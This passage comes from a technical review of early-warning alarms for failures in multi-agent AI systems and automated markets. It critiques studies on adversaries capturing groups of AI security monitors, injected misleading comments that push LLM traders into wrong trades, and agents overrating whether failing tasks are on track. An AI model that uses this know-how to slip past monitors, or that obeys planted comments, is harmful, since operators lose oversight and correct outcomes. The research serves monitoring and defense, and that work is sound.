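The fixed point is an average level that doesn't change from round to round. Four runs with six adversaries therefore had the same forecast, but their capture streaks began in rounds 9, 19, 20 and 43. An operator can use the equation to rank deployments by how much a committed minority would shift them, which helps in deciding which group needs more human review, but can't use it to decide when to step in. The operator would also need to know the number of adversaries, which is usually what an alarm is meant to detect.

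A group's sensitivity to adversaries can improve without delaying captures. Magistrali and Shani ran six groups with and without six adversaries, and varied what honest agents saw of one another's reasons.

| Honest agents' reasons | Dismissal, no attack | Dismissal, attack | Captures under attack | Mean rounds to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 56% | 70% | 6 of 6 | 19.7 |
| Visible | 62% | 65% | 6 of 6 | 16.5 |
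| Replaced by random words | 37% | 51% | 1 of 6 | 55.5 (counting no capture as 60) |

Making reasons visible reduced the attack's effect from 14 percentage points to 3, but the group started closer to the threshold and crossed it slightly sooner. The chance calculation gives 45 rounds for an average of 65%, so either the agents moved together in this condition or some runs drifted well above the average.

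A simple alarm on the group's average dismissal probability might have given better warning than variance or autocorrelation. In normal rounds, this average had a standard deviation of 0.054, and six adversaries raised it by about 0.16, or three standard deviations. By the logarithmic rule for detection delay, a CUSUM with one false alarm per 1,000 rounds would need about two rounds to detect this shift once the adversaries' choices had filled the memories. In the six attacked runs with hidden reasons, capture came after 4, 5, 7, 20, 34 and 48 rounds, so the alarm would probably have preceded most of the captures. The published warning test did not include this signal. Because a capture consists of dismissals, the average is nearly the outcome metric itself, which in this experiment may well have given better warning than the precursors.

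### Societies with different values

*Human Values Matter* studies population collapse in a simulation of 25 GPT-4o agents. Every day, each agent chooses one of three factories and shares that factory's output with the other agents who chose it. An agent that can't consume a fixed amount of resources is removed. Agents can send messages, give gifts and attack one another. The researchers use instructions to strengthen or suppress a single value, such as benevolence, and track the population's size.

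From many runs, they estimate how much the population changes on average at each size. The average change is zero at two sizes. The higher one is stable, and the lower one is a threshold below which the society tends to keep shrinking. The difference between them is the number of residents the society can lose and still recover.

| Agents' instructions | Distance to the threshold, in residents |
|---|---|
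| No value changed | 19.0 |
| Benevolence suppressed | 5.4 |
| Desire for power suppressed | 11.2 |
| Respect for tradition suppressed | 21.4 |

Like the response function, this distance measures vulnerability, but it is harder to obtain because estimating the threshold requires data from societies that came near or fell below it. An operator could use the distance to reject a set of instructions before deployment, but only after observing the collapse of similar societies.

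The autocorrelations of population size described earlier also show only a difference between conditions. They would be a warning only if autocorrelation rose within a society before its collapse, and rose more than in societies with the same instructions that survived to the same day. If an analyst pooled the conditions, a monitor could score well just by detecting which societies lacked benevolence, much as it could by detecting which programming tasks were hard. The researchers describe their use of tipping points and slowing down as an empirical diagnostic for finite simulations.

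### Early choices in songs and posts

Experiments on song recommendation, information cascades and traffic took early measurements that are relevant to later outcomes. None of the three reports an alarm with a threshold and a false-alarm rate among its main results.

In the song experiment, Hashemi and colleagues correlated each song's share of recommendations among the first 30 agents, about 4% of the run, with its share among the remaining 690. The early shares were a useful forecast. They predicted the later shares better than the songs' independent appeal did, both when the titles were sorted, as described earlier, and in 12 of the 13 models when agents saw the counts in random order.

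An early lead predicts which songs will win, but it isn't enough to show that the group has stopped using its own judgement, which an alarm would have to detect. If 30 agents each picked four of the 48 songs at random, the average song would get 2.5 picks and the most-picked song about six, so even a healthy population would appear to have a favourite.

The most useful comparison would be between groups that later return to their independent preferences and groups that don't, when all of them see the counts. Hashemi and colleagues measured this return by splitting each run in half and checking whether the second half agreed better with independent appeal. In the human experiment they built on, agreement improved in 15 of 16 groups. Among the language models, it rose in some groups and fell in others, with an average change near zero when the list was sorted. An alarm test could check whether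 anything in the first 30 choices differs between groups that later return and groups that don't.

Networks of agents allow a more exact forecast. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated 1,000 agents that run on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and decide whether to share a political post. Each agent learns how many accounts it follows (k) and how many of them have already shared the post (m). Baumann and Starnini first put every combination to a single agent 200 times, which gave the probability f(m, k) of sharing. An agent that declines gets another chance whenever a further contact shares, so the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is

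$$F(m,k) = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(1-f(j,k)\bigr)$$

If f is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for one, two and three sharing contacts, F after the third is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.685. The agent is more likely to share than the 0.5 for three contacts alone would suggest, because it was exposed repeatedly.

A standard theory of cascades, with this response as input, predicted how far posts spread in the full simulations. It also predicted the tipping seed, the share of agents that must start with the post for it to reach at least half the network. In networks with a few very well-connected agents, the tipping seed ranged from 5.6% to 14.7%, depending on the post.

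The forecast failed when it did not account for how many contacts each agent had. An agent with 2 sharing contacts out of 10 shared at most 1% of the time, while one with 20 out of 100 shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Averaged over these differences, the forecast predicted that a post could take over the well-connected network from almost no seed. To forecast a cascade, an operator therefore has to log each agent's number of contacts as well as the total number of shares.

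Measuring one agent was enough here because the agents have no memory and see only the post and the two numbers. Magistrali and Shani's agents have memories, and a forecast based on tests of a single agent overestimated their normal dismissal by 0.18.

The tipping seed could serve as an alarm threshold, triggered when the fraction of agents that have posted approaches it. But Baumann and Starnini placed their seeds at random, while the agents who share during a cascade are connected to one another, so the same fraction could have different implications midway through a cascade. They compared final cascade sizes, and the false-alarm rate of such a rule is unknown.

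### Before the first hard braking

The clearest sequence of events comes from a traffic simulation. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (Qi and Guan, 2026) simulates 22 cars on a 230-metre ring road, a set-up in which human drivers produced stop-and-go waves in 2008. A language model, GLM-4-Flash, adjusts each car's target speed every half second, and a conventional safety program prevents collisions. The cars start evenly spaced and at the same speed, but waves still form. With the safety program alone, traffic flows smoothly.

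In one run that Qi and Guan trace, the gap in front of the most affected car shrank from 5.83 to 4.35 metres in the 5.4 seconds before the first hard braking. A wave then spread backwards from car to car. In a separate run with a perfectly uniform start, the cars' desired speeds already had a standard deviation of 0.06 metres per second after half a second. If the first hard braking counts as the onset, an alarm could give at most 5.4 seconds of warning, or about eleven decisions per car.

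The spread in desired speeds changes first, but it may be a poor warning sign because it could trigger an alarm whether or not traffic keeps flowing. With only ten cars on the same road, all controlled by the model, speeds still varied, but traffic kept flowing because the gaps of about 18.5 metres were too large for small errors to close. The shrinking gap between cars is a better candidate, since it measures how much room is left before a car has to brake hard.

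Qi and Guan also tried to forecast the share of model-driven cars at which waves appear, using a formula based on the spread in speeds, the spare gap and the time the gap takes to erode. They fitted the erosion time to the 22-car road. For 18 cars, the formula gives 50%, and the observed transition lies between 33% and 50%. For 14 cars, it gives 110%, which would mean no waves, but waves appeared between 64% and 79%. The formula was much less accurate than the response function was for the security monitors, and Qi and Guan present it only as a guide to which factors matter.

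Qi and Guan's mixed fleets could be used to test an alarm. With two model-driven cars among the 22, all three runs flowed freely, and with six, all ten became congested. With five, 6 of 11 runs became congested, although only the random seed differed (and one seed appeared twice). A monitor couldn't predict which of these 11 runs would become congested from the set-up, because they all had the same one. Qi and Guan report that gaps below 2.5 metres were far more common in the more congested of these runs, but they didn't check whether the gaps came before the congestion, so the count classifies the runs without giving a warning. The same logs could be used to check whether the smallest gap in the first few seconds already separates the two groups. With six runs against five, the AUROC of a useless signal has a standard error of 0.18, so a convincing answer would take many more runs.

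## Evidence from automated markets

Markets produce prices throughout the day, so a market collapse is easier to date than the failure of a team writing software. Markets also have many automated participants and detailed records. In *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2012) report that high-frequency firms made up about 2% of US trading firms but had accounted for over 70% of US equity trading volume since 2009. They counted more than three million quote changes on an average day in May 2010 for one S&P 500 futures contract.

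Public records rarely show which firm placed an order, so researchers usually need simulations to study how individual traders influence one another. The trading programs of 2010 were not language models, so evidence about them applies to groups of AI agents only by analogy.

### Measuring agreement with curvature

Established measures of herding use prices or trading totals, which change only after traders have acted. *GeomHerd* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2026) looks for herding in the actions themselves. The software records whether each agent buys, holds or sells at every step. For each pair of agents, it calculates the share of the last 100 steps in which both took the same action, and connects the two in a graph if that share is above one half. It redraws the graph every ten steps.

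The next quantity, Ollivier-Ricci curvature, measures how far two connected agents share the same neighbours. Imagine that each agent has a pile of sand, half of it on the agent itself and the other half spread equally over its neighbours. W is the least work, in sand times distance, that turns agent i's pile into agent j's. If d is the length of the edge between them, the curvature is

$$\kappa(i,j) = 1 - \frac{W(i,j)}{d(i,j)}$$

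In this example, a single edge joins two groups of four agents, and every agent is connected to the others in its group. All edges have length 1. Two agents in the same group, neither of them at the end of the joining edge, have similar piles. Moving a third of the sand by one step makes the piles identical, so the curvature is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. Across the joining edge, three quarters of the sand has to change groups, and much of it starts or ends a step further away, so W is 1.5 and the curvature is −0.5. Curvature is therefore positive inside a cluster and negative on a bridge between clusters.

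(The paper sets an edge's length equal to the agents' agreement and claims that this shortens edges between like-minded agents, when it lengthens them. The slip has no effect if edges are simply present or absent, as an appendix describes them, because every length is then 1.)

Yang and colleagues derive four signals:

- The mean curvature of clearly positive edges (above 0.1) should rise as agents form a tight group.
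- The share of clearly negative edges (below −0.1) should rise as bridges multiply, along which trouble can spread.
- The singularity time comes from Ricci flow, a procedure that shortens positively curved edges and stretches negatively curved ones. In the example, the two groups contract while the bridge stretches. The singularity time is how long the flow runs before some edge's curvature heads towards minus infinity.
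- The effective vocabulary measures the diversity of the agents' actions. The software sorts actions into 64 fixed categories and calculates exp(H), where H is the entropy in natural units. The result is 64 if agents use all categories equally, 4 if they use only four equally, and 1 if they all do the same thing.

The singularity time is time inside the calculation, not in the market, so a value of 5 doesn't mean herding will start in five steps.

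### Early alarms in healthy runs

Yang and colleagues ran the test in a simulated market with 66 agents and four assets. Each agent's next action depends on a private signal, its neighbours' average action and chance. They ran the simulation 80 times at each of five levels of neighbour influence, which gave 240 herding runs at the three higher levels and 160 healthy runs at the two lower levels. The onset is the first step at which a measure of the agents' alignment passes 0.5. The main alarm is a cumulative sum (CUSUM) on positive curvature.

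The paper does not make clear whether language models made the decisions in these runs. It describes each trader as a separate call to a model, but also describes the simulator's agents as following a formula. The indicators gave several hundred steps of warning, so calling a model for each of 66 agents at every step would have taken millions of calls over 400 runs. It is safest to treat the results as evidence about simple simulated traders.

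Yang and colleagues report a median lead of 272 steps in their abstract. With the setting that produced this figure, the alarm went off in 52% of the herding runs and 76% of the healthy ones. A stricter setting reduced these shares to 4% and 7%, or about nine herding runs and eleven healthy ones, with a median lead of 178 steps. In all 25 settings they tried, the alarm went off more often in healthy runs than in herding runs. Strongly coupled agents may already agree during the baseline period, which would leave little room for agreement to rise.

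A long lead is weak evidence that an alarm like this works. LSV, an established measure of the imbalance between buying and selling, had an even longer median lead of 355 steps, but it went off in every run, including the healthy ones.

The detectors were not set to the same false-alarm rate. Among those that went off at all, the rate ranged from 7% to 100% of healthy runs. The 25 settings allow a rough match, so the table pairs each price-based detector with the curvature setting closest to its false-alarm rate. One price-based detector, CSAD, is the average distance between individual assets' returns and the market's return. This distance shrinks when traders herd. Two others calculate curvature on graphs of correlated prices, and the last is a graph-based variant of CSAD.

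| Price-based detector | False alarms | Herding runs detected | Median lead | Curvature: false alarms | Detected | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 68% | 100% | 180 | 70% | 46% | 273 |
| Price graph, 2016 method | 55% | 95% | 80 | 54% | 32% | 252 |
| Price graph, 2026 method | 49% | 79% | 20 | 51% | 31% | 253 |
| Graph-based CSAD | 23% | 85% | −42 | 26% | 15% | 218 |

Curvature has the longer leads, but they cover only the 46% of herding runs in which its alarm went off. CSAD warned at least 180 steps ahead in half of all herding runs, which curvature can't have matched because it went off in fewer than half. Both price-graph methods also did better than curvature by this measure, warning at least 80 and 20 steps ahead in half of all herding runs. Curvature might have an advantage only over the last detector, which usually goes off after the onset.

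Yang and colleagues also compared lead times under a strict setting, using only runs where both alarms went off. In the nine such runs for curvature and CSAD, the curvature alarm came about 43 steps later, a difference that could easily be chance. Curvature gave earlier warning in the other three comparisons, but only one had a p-value below 0.05 (0.03, from eight runs), and it would not be significant after Holm's correction for four tests.

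The theory in the paper gives no reason to expect a lead over CSAD. It links the two measures by

$$\text{CSAD}_t \approx \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{1-\bar\kappa_t}$$

where σ is the size of the random part of returns and κ̄ is the mean curvature. Both sides refer to the same moment. The derivation also has a gap. It assumes that each return is a shared movement plus noise of fixed size, but subtracting the shared movement leaves only the noise, which does not shrink as agents herd.

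Yang and colleagues claim that the four signals together detect collapse earlier than any one of them, but they didn't test an alarm that uses all four. On its own, the singularity time detected 3% of herding runs, with a median lead of −93 steps. The effective vocabulary tended to fall about 15 steps before curvature rose, so it may be worth including in a combined alarm, but it has no published false-alarm rate. Yang and colleagues also fed mean curvature, singularity time and vocabulary into a model that forecasts the next price. During herding, its errors were smaller than those of a model using prices alone, but this doesn't show that combining the signals would set off an alarm sooner.

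None of the quantitative results comes from a real market. Yang and colleagues did use real data to build a graph of investment funds, connecting those with overlapping holdings in the quarterly reports that US regulators require. They write that the graph identifies known periods of stress, such as late 2008, but they don't quantify this. In a physics simulation of flocking, curvature separated ordered from disordered runs with an AUROC of 0.99, but they measured it at the onset, so this is classification rather than prediction. The alarm tuned on the market simulation went off in none of the 100 flocking runs.

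### VPIN and the Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, starting at 13:32 Chicago time, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Easley and colleagues argued that an indicator, the volume-synchronized probability of informed trading (VPIN), had signalled danger beforehand.

VPIN is meant to detect trouble for market makers, the firms that offer to buy and sell at any time. They lose money when the traders on the other side know more than they do, and one-sided trading is a sign of this. If their losses grow, they may withdraw and leave others with nobody to trade with. The version in Easley and colleagues works as follows:

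1. Divide all trading into buckets of equal volume V, each a fiftieth of an average day's volume.
2. Split each minute's volume into buying and selling according to the price change ΔP over that minute. The share of buying is Z(ΔP/σ), where Z is the cumulative normal distribution and σ the usual size of a change.
3. Average the imbalance between buying and selling over the last n = 50 buckets:

$$\text{VPIN} = \frac{\sum_{\tau=1}^{n}|V_\tau^{\text{sell}} - V_\tau^{\text{buy}}|}{nV}$$

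If the price stays the same during a minute, half the volume counts as buying, and if it rises by one standard deviation, 84% counts as buying. An earlier version counted a minute's whole volume as buying if the price rose and as selling if it fell.

Easley and colleagues report that VPIN reached an extreme level, defined as the top 10% of its values, at least two hours before the crash. They calculated that threshold from their entire sample, which includes the crash and the following year, though they found that VPIN's distribution hardly changed after the crash. They had applied for a patent on VPIN and disclosed a financial interest in it.

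#### The objection about timing

Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated the indicator from a complete record of trades and found that its level just before the crash was not exceptional. The earlier version stood at 0.53, a level it had exceeded on 26 days (4.3%) since January 2008, and it reached its record only after the crash was over. The newer version had exceeded its own pre-crash level on 49 days (8.1%). An alarm set at either level would have gone off about once or twice a month, though not all of these alarms would have been pointless, because some of those days fell in a period of real financial turmoil.

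The top 10% sounds rarer than it is because VPIN produces about 50 values a day. Andersen and Bondarenko (2013), in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, convert the thresholds for the newer version into days:

| Threshold, as a share of all VPIN values | Days on which VPIN exceeds it |
|---|---|
| Top 10% | 16.2% |
| Top 5% | 8.4% |
| Top 1% | 3.1% |

#### The objection about volume and volatility

Fast trading raises the earlier version of VPIN even if buying and selling are balanced. Andersen and Bondarenko describe a bucket of 1,000 contracts traded over six minutes, with equal volumes in rising and falling minutes, so the imbalance is 0. If the same trades happen twice as fast, they fill three minutes and the imbalance is 0.40. If they all happen within one minute, they all count as buying or all as selling, and the imbalance is 1. If each minute's direction were a coin toss, the expected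 imbalance would be 0.25 for a bucket spanning ten minutes of equal volume, 0.5 for two minutes and 1 for one. Between 13:40 and 13:55 on the day of the crash, buckets filled in less than a minute.

The newer version has a more direct link to volatility, meaning the size of price changes. A minute in which the price moves by one standard deviation, up or down, counts as a 68% imbalance whatever the traders were doing. VPIN then predicts volatility partly because large price changes tend to follow large price changes. A fair test therefore compares it with simpler predictors. Andersen and Bondarenko measured how much of the variation in volatility over the next 50 buckets each one explains:

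| Predictor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| VPIN, earlier version | 8% |
| Trading volume | 34% |
| VPIN, newer version | 39% |
| VIX, an index of expected volatility | 78% |

When they replaced the minutes with blocks of equal volume, which removes the effect of trading speed, high VPIN went with lower future volatility.

An outcome metric may also have given the stronger signal that day. At 13:00, the VIX relative to its average over the previous 21 days was close to the top 1% of its values, while the newer VPIN was only around the top 20%. Andersen and Bondarenko chose this comparison after the event and did not count false alarms, so it illustrates the need for a benchmark but does not show that VIX gives reliable warnings.

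#### The reply

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) wrote in a rejoinder, also titled *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, that their critics "attack a methodology we do not advocate". They argued that independent research and the critics' own results supported VPIN. Andersen and Bondarenko quote them as dismissing isolated earlier peaks as irrelevant because VPIN had stayed above its 99% level for more than an hour before the crash.

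This last point conflicts with the recalculation, in which the earlier version had reached its 98.5% level by 13:30 and the newer one its 94.7% level, so neither was above 99% even at the end of that hour. The complaint about methodology also applies to only part of the critique, because the published article tests the newer version too.

Easley and colleagues argued that speeding up all trading leaves the expected imbalance unchanged, which assumes that imbalance is evenly spread within a bucket. In their own data, the measured imbalance rose gradually as buckets filled in fewer time intervals, though it never approached 1. They also argued that sorting individual trades into buys and sells is hopeless in fast markets, so they used price changes instead. Andersen and Bondarenko report that sorting individual trades misclassified 2.3% of volume per bucket, compared with 8.3% for the one-minute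 method, and that the one-minute method's errors grew with volatility.

The supporting research included a search over 16,000 versions of VPIN at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where López de Prado was an affiliate. When VPIN was in its top 1%, above-average volatility followed 93% of the time, averaged over many futures contracts. Andersen and Bondarenko used the top 5% of current volatility as the signal for S&P 500 futures, and above-average volatility followed 100% of the time. The two tests cover different contracts and time horizons, but the second shows how easily a signal can meet this criterion.

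Andersen and Bondarenko have the better case on timing and on the need for benchmarks. One crash is not enough to establish how often VPIN precedes crashes, so the dispute doesn't rule out imbalance as a precursor. A variant that kept the sign of each imbalance, so that buying and selling could cancel over time, looked more promising. Its results hardly depended on where the first bucket started, and they showed selling pressure building from noon. But the variant may only have tracked the falling price, and Andersen and Bondarenko did not test it as an alarm.

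### Traders that share a mistake

Simulations with language models can help explain why many agents trade the same way. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (September 2026) splits each agent's trade into a response to the gap between price and true value, and a remainder. The earlier formula for correlated decisions also applies to these remainders. If they have variance σ² and a positive average correlation ρ, adding agents can't reduce the variance of the average remainder below ρσ².

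Suppose 50 agents each have variance σ² = 0.04, and the correlation between any two is ρ = 0.1. The variance of their average is 0.0047. If better models halve σ² to 0.02 but raise ρ to 0.5, the variance of the average more than doubles to 0.0102, even though each agent varies less.

The researchers gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. Residuals were more strongly correlated between more capable models, but sharing a developer made no significant difference. Using models from different developers might therefore do little to diversify a group. The 21 pairs of models are not independent, because each model appears in six of them, so the p-values of 0.001 or below overstate how certain the trend is.

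The next experiment simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. Its true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price stayed closer to the true value. This benefit came from having informed traders rather than more capable ones. Among the three models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest general capability scores but produced the largest average pricing error, 2.10, because it traded cautiously. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had the lowest scores and the smallest error, 1.33.

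The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round, all saying that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and that agents should trade on a lower estimate. An agent that believed this would value the asset at 96 or less when its true value was 120. With the price near 100, it would sell when it should buy. In a market of only language models, the average error was five to seven times that of random traders. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 42% of Sonnet's did so when the comments were misleading.

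The comments contained an instruction, so the experiment partly measures obedience. Each condition also had only three runs. The experiment still shows that accuracy under normal conditions does not protect a group whose members all receive the same false information.

### Monitoring correlated errors

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* recommends auditing the correlation between agents as well as evaluating each model. An operator who measures only individual errors knows σ² but not ρ, and so can't calculate the floor ρσ².

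The audit should compare the agents' errors, not their decisions. With neutral comments, the agents' orders all went in the right direction, so an alarm triggered by agreement would have gone off while they were correcting the price. GeomHerd's graph has the same weakness because it connects both traders who copy one another and traders who respond correctly to the same news. Identifying errors requires knowing the right answers, which a simulated market provides but a real market does not. An operator of AI agents could mix in tasks with known answers and check whether the agents get the same ones wrong.

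An audit under normal conditions would still underestimate the danger, because the misleading comments created a shared error that was absent before. Operators could repeat the audit in a sealed copy of the system and give every agent the same false report. Like the forecasts for groups of security monitors, the result would measure vulnerability but would not predict when a failure will start. To get a warning, operators could log which sources the agents rely on and watch for the agents suddenly converging on one. In the simulation, the misleading comments reached the agents before they traded, so this signal could in principle come before the price moved. The researchers did not test such an alarm.

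## Evidence from agent teams working on tasks

When a team of agents answers a question or writes a program, nobody can grade the result until the team finishes, so any alarm during the run comes before the outcome metric. It is harder to tell how many healthy runs also set off the alarm and whether acting on it helps. Two studies and one developer's experiment have looked for early signs of failure in teams. Three more studies, of single agents and dialogues, help explain why such signs are hard to find.

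### Warnings in a three-agent team

Li and colleagues gave their three-agent team all 165 validation tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. The orchestrator, which directed the other two agents, had at most eight steps per task. The software described earlier monitored each run for loops, tool errors and unproductive steps. A run counted as usable if the team delivered a final answer that the orchestrator marked usable. All other runs counted as failed.

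The team produced 98 usable runs and 67 failed ones, and 56 of the failed runs and 27 of the usable ones drew at least one warning. The text doesn't give the figure of 27, which comes from subtracting the 56 failed runs from the 83 runs with warnings listed in a table (23, 44 and 16 at the three levels of difficulty).

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 56 | 11 | 67 |
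| Usable | 27 | 71 | 98 |

The correlation between warning and failure in this table is

$$\frac{56\times 71-27\times 11}{\sqrt{83\times 82\times 67\times 98}}=0.55$$

which matches the 0.550 that Li and colleagues report. The warnings caught 84% of failures, with false alarms in 28% of usable runs. Two-thirds of the warnings were right, but this share would fall to about a quarter if 10% of runs failed instead of 41%.

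Watching for several problems together worked better than any of the simple counts in the study. The number of tool errors had a correlation of 0.391 with failure, total tokens 0.267 and tool calls 0.176. This is weak evidence for combining signals because Li and colleagues did not compare the two approaches at the same false-alarm rate. Some warnings were also close to being part of the outcome, since loops were one of the main causes of failure and at least one run ended with the status "repeated action loop".

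A usable answer could also be wrong. A language model graded 30 usable answers, ten from each level, and judged 12 correct. If each level's share of correct answers holds across all 98 usable answers, about 43 were correct. Anywhere from none to all of the 27 usable runs with a warning could have had correct answers, so the false-alarm rate among correct runs could be anywhere from 0% to 63%.

In failed runs, an average of 58.1% of tokens were used after the first warning, only 8.1 percentage points more than the 50% expected from an alarm at a random point. On the hardest tasks, the share was only 46.8%. Stopping at every warning would have cut token use in an average failed run by about 49% (56/67 × 58.1%), but it would have discarded 27 of the 98 usable answers.

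Li and colleagues recommend using warnings to change what the team does instead of stopping it automatically. They tested this policy on ten tasks of medium difficulty. After a loop warning, the team had to search differently, and after a warning about missing evidence, it had to open a source. Eight of the ten runs produced usable answers, compared with 62% of earlier medium-difficulty runs without the policy. If the policy had no effect, at least eight of ten runs would still produce usable answers 19% of the time by chance.

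The share of tokens spent after the first warning was 30.4% in the pilot, compared with 63.8% before. But the 30.4% comes from the pilot's only failed run with a warning. Either an earlier stop or a later warning would have lowered the share.

### An alarm at the decisive error

In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read a team's log and decide after every step whether to raise an alarm. Many of the teams had two roles, such as a solver and a verifier. The model had to find the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

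Zhang and colleagues labelled these errors in 1,114 failed runs. They made about two-thirds of these runs by inserting a fault, such as a calculation slip or a skipped check, into a successful run and keeping the altered run if it failed. The remaining runs had failed naturally. For these, they used some calls to a language model to propose a decisive step and others to check it. They accepted a label only if a majority of the checks confirmed that the error was real, substantial, decisive and the earliest of its kind.

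Training had two stages. The first used pairs of logs that were identical except that the second included the decisive error. The model learned to let the first log continue and to raise an alarm on the second. The second stage used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for letting a safe log continue and −1 for confusing safe and failing logs. For a correct alarm, the reward depended on whether the model named the right agent and on how close the step it named, k̂, was to the true step k*:

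$$r_{\text{step}} = \exp\left(-\frac{(\hat k-k^*)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The next table compares the result with that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest general-purpose model tested. Exact-F1 is a score out of 100 that penalises both missed errors and alarms for the wrong step.

| | AgentForesight | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Exact step named, share of failed runs | 59.5% | 54.0% |
| False alarms, share of safe runs | 2.4% | 43.2% |
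| Mean distance from the true step | 0.59 steps | 1.77 steps |
| Exact-F1 | 66.4 | 46.6 |

Most of the improvement is in false alarms, but the safe runs were unusually clean. Zhang and colleagues included a run as safe only if its result was right, no tool call had failed and a language model rated every step as on track. Real teams also succeed after correcting a mistake, and such runs would probably cause more false alarms. The test set contained about 170 safe runs, so the 2.4% false-alarm rate corresponds to about four runs.

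AgentForesight's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro was largest on tasks where most errors had been planted. It led by 30 points of Exact-F1 on coding, where all the failures came from planted errors, and by 27 points on mathematics, where 84% did. On search and question-answering tasks, where about two-thirds of the failures were natural, it led by only 7 points. The model may have learned what planted errors look like, although natural errors may also be harder to locate.

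A second benchmark, Who&When, contains only failed runs from other teams. AgentForesight's step accuracy on it was 57.69%, compared with 38.10% for GPT-4.1. These scores can't be based on the same number of runs, because 57.69% requires a multiple of 26, 38.10% requires a multiple of 21, and no multiple of both is as small as the benchmark's total of 127. Each score probably covers only the runs in which that model raised an alarm. If so, the scores leave out missed failures, and a model that raises few alarms can look more accurate than it is.

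An AgentForesight alarm at the decisive error comes before the final result but after the error itself, because an alarm may name only a step that has already happened. In the first training stage, the model also learns not to raise an alarm one step before the error. If the error counts as the onset of failure, AgentForesight detects failures rather than predicting them. The alarm can still be useful because it may come before other agents build on the error.

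The average step error of 0.59 compares the true step of the error with the step the model identifies, so it does not measure how quickly the alarm comes. An alarm at step 12 that correctly traces the error to step 5 has a step error of 0 but comes seven steps late. The time left to act also depends on the task. Coding runs lasted about ten turns, and their decisive errors were mostly in the second half, so even an immediate alarm would usually leave fewer than five turns.

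### Short and long warning horizons

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict failures on four benchmarks: WebArena (web browsing), τ²-Bench (customer service), SkillsBench (varied tasks) and TerminalBench (work on a command line). None of these benchmarks tests a team of agents. The 17 "agent implementations" in the data are alternative programs that each work alone. τ²-Bench comes closest to testing a team, because its agent talks to a simulated customer.

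PrefixGuard sorts each step into one of 16 or 32 event types and passes that type to a small neural network that keeps a running summary of the earlier steps. Training requires only the final result of each run. For a horizon H, a step counts as a positive example if the run fails within the next H steps. With H = 3, the network learns to recognise imminent failures, and with an unlimited horizon it learns to recognise runs that will eventually fail.

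Huang and colleagues set every alarm threshold using successful runs, aiming for false alarms in 10% of them. For the results below, the false alarm rates in the test ranged from 7% to 13%. "Caught" is the share of failed runs with an alarm before the last step. "Lead" is the share of the run remaining when the alarm is raised, averaged over all failed runs, with misses counted as zero. The baseline is a neural network (an LSTM) whose only input is the name and status of each tool call.

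| Benchmark | PrefixGuard, H = 3: caught | Lead | PrefixGuard, unlimited: caught | Lead | LSTM, unlimited: caught | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 51% | 4% | 66% | 40% | 35% | 12% |
| τ²-Bench | 99.7% | 17% | 88% | 55% | 75% | 16% |
| SkillsBench | 74% | 6% | 70% | 56% | 90% | 12% |
| TerminalBench | 96% | 22% | 88% | 62% | 99% | 13% |

A longer horizon gave much more lead time on all four benchmarks but caught fewer failures on three of them. The LSTM caught more failures than PrefixGuard on SkillsBench and TerminalBench, but mostly near the end. An operator who needs time to respond would probably prefer PrefixGuard, while one who only wants to stop bad results from being delivered might prefer the LSTM.

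Huang and colleagues also compared the methods by area under the precision-recall curve, which equals the base rate for random predictions. PrefixGuard beat the LSTM by 12 to 22 percentage points, averaged over horizons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was given the same records but not trained for the task, did much worse. On SkillsBench with H = 3, it scored 0.080, about chance level.

These are good results at similar false-alarm rates, but the long lead times may come from recognising hard tasks, since every task in the test set also appeared in training. A simpler model that averaged the words of all steps so far, ignoring their order, scored within 0.005 of PrefixGuard at the unlimited horizon on all four benchmarks. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured performance on new tasks or agents. Their baselines also lacked a simple step counter.

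Huang and colleagues checked 359 customer-service runs against five explicit rules, such as not changing an order whose status forbids it. The agents broke at least one rule in 19 of the 94 failed runs and 21 of the 265 successful ones. An alarm on any violation would therefore catch 20% of failures and go off falsely in 8% of successful runs. It could catch a smaller share of failures on new data, because Huang and colleagues wrote the rules after inspecting failures. A violation may also matter even if the task succeeds.

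### When the evidence appears

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's own model can recognise that a task is hopeless. They used five models, each working alone on puzzles, search questions, programming tasks and a warehouse simulation. They recorded complete runs and replayed them step by step. After each step, they asked the same model to estimate how much more of its budget it needed or to declare the task impossible.

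In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. This share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. In every environment, all five models underestimated the remaining budget more often than they overestimated it. An agent's report that its work is on track is therefore weak evidence that it is.

Even so, stopping at the first "impossible" would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6–4.2 percentage points. The saving could not have exceeded 20% if the first "impossible" had always come in the last fifth of a run, so some models evidently gave that answer earlier and then reversed it, which this stopping rule ignores. The savings were close to zero on search questions, where runs were short.

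The published rate of false stops, between 2.2% and 6.6%, is per estimate in successful runs, so the rate per run would be higher.

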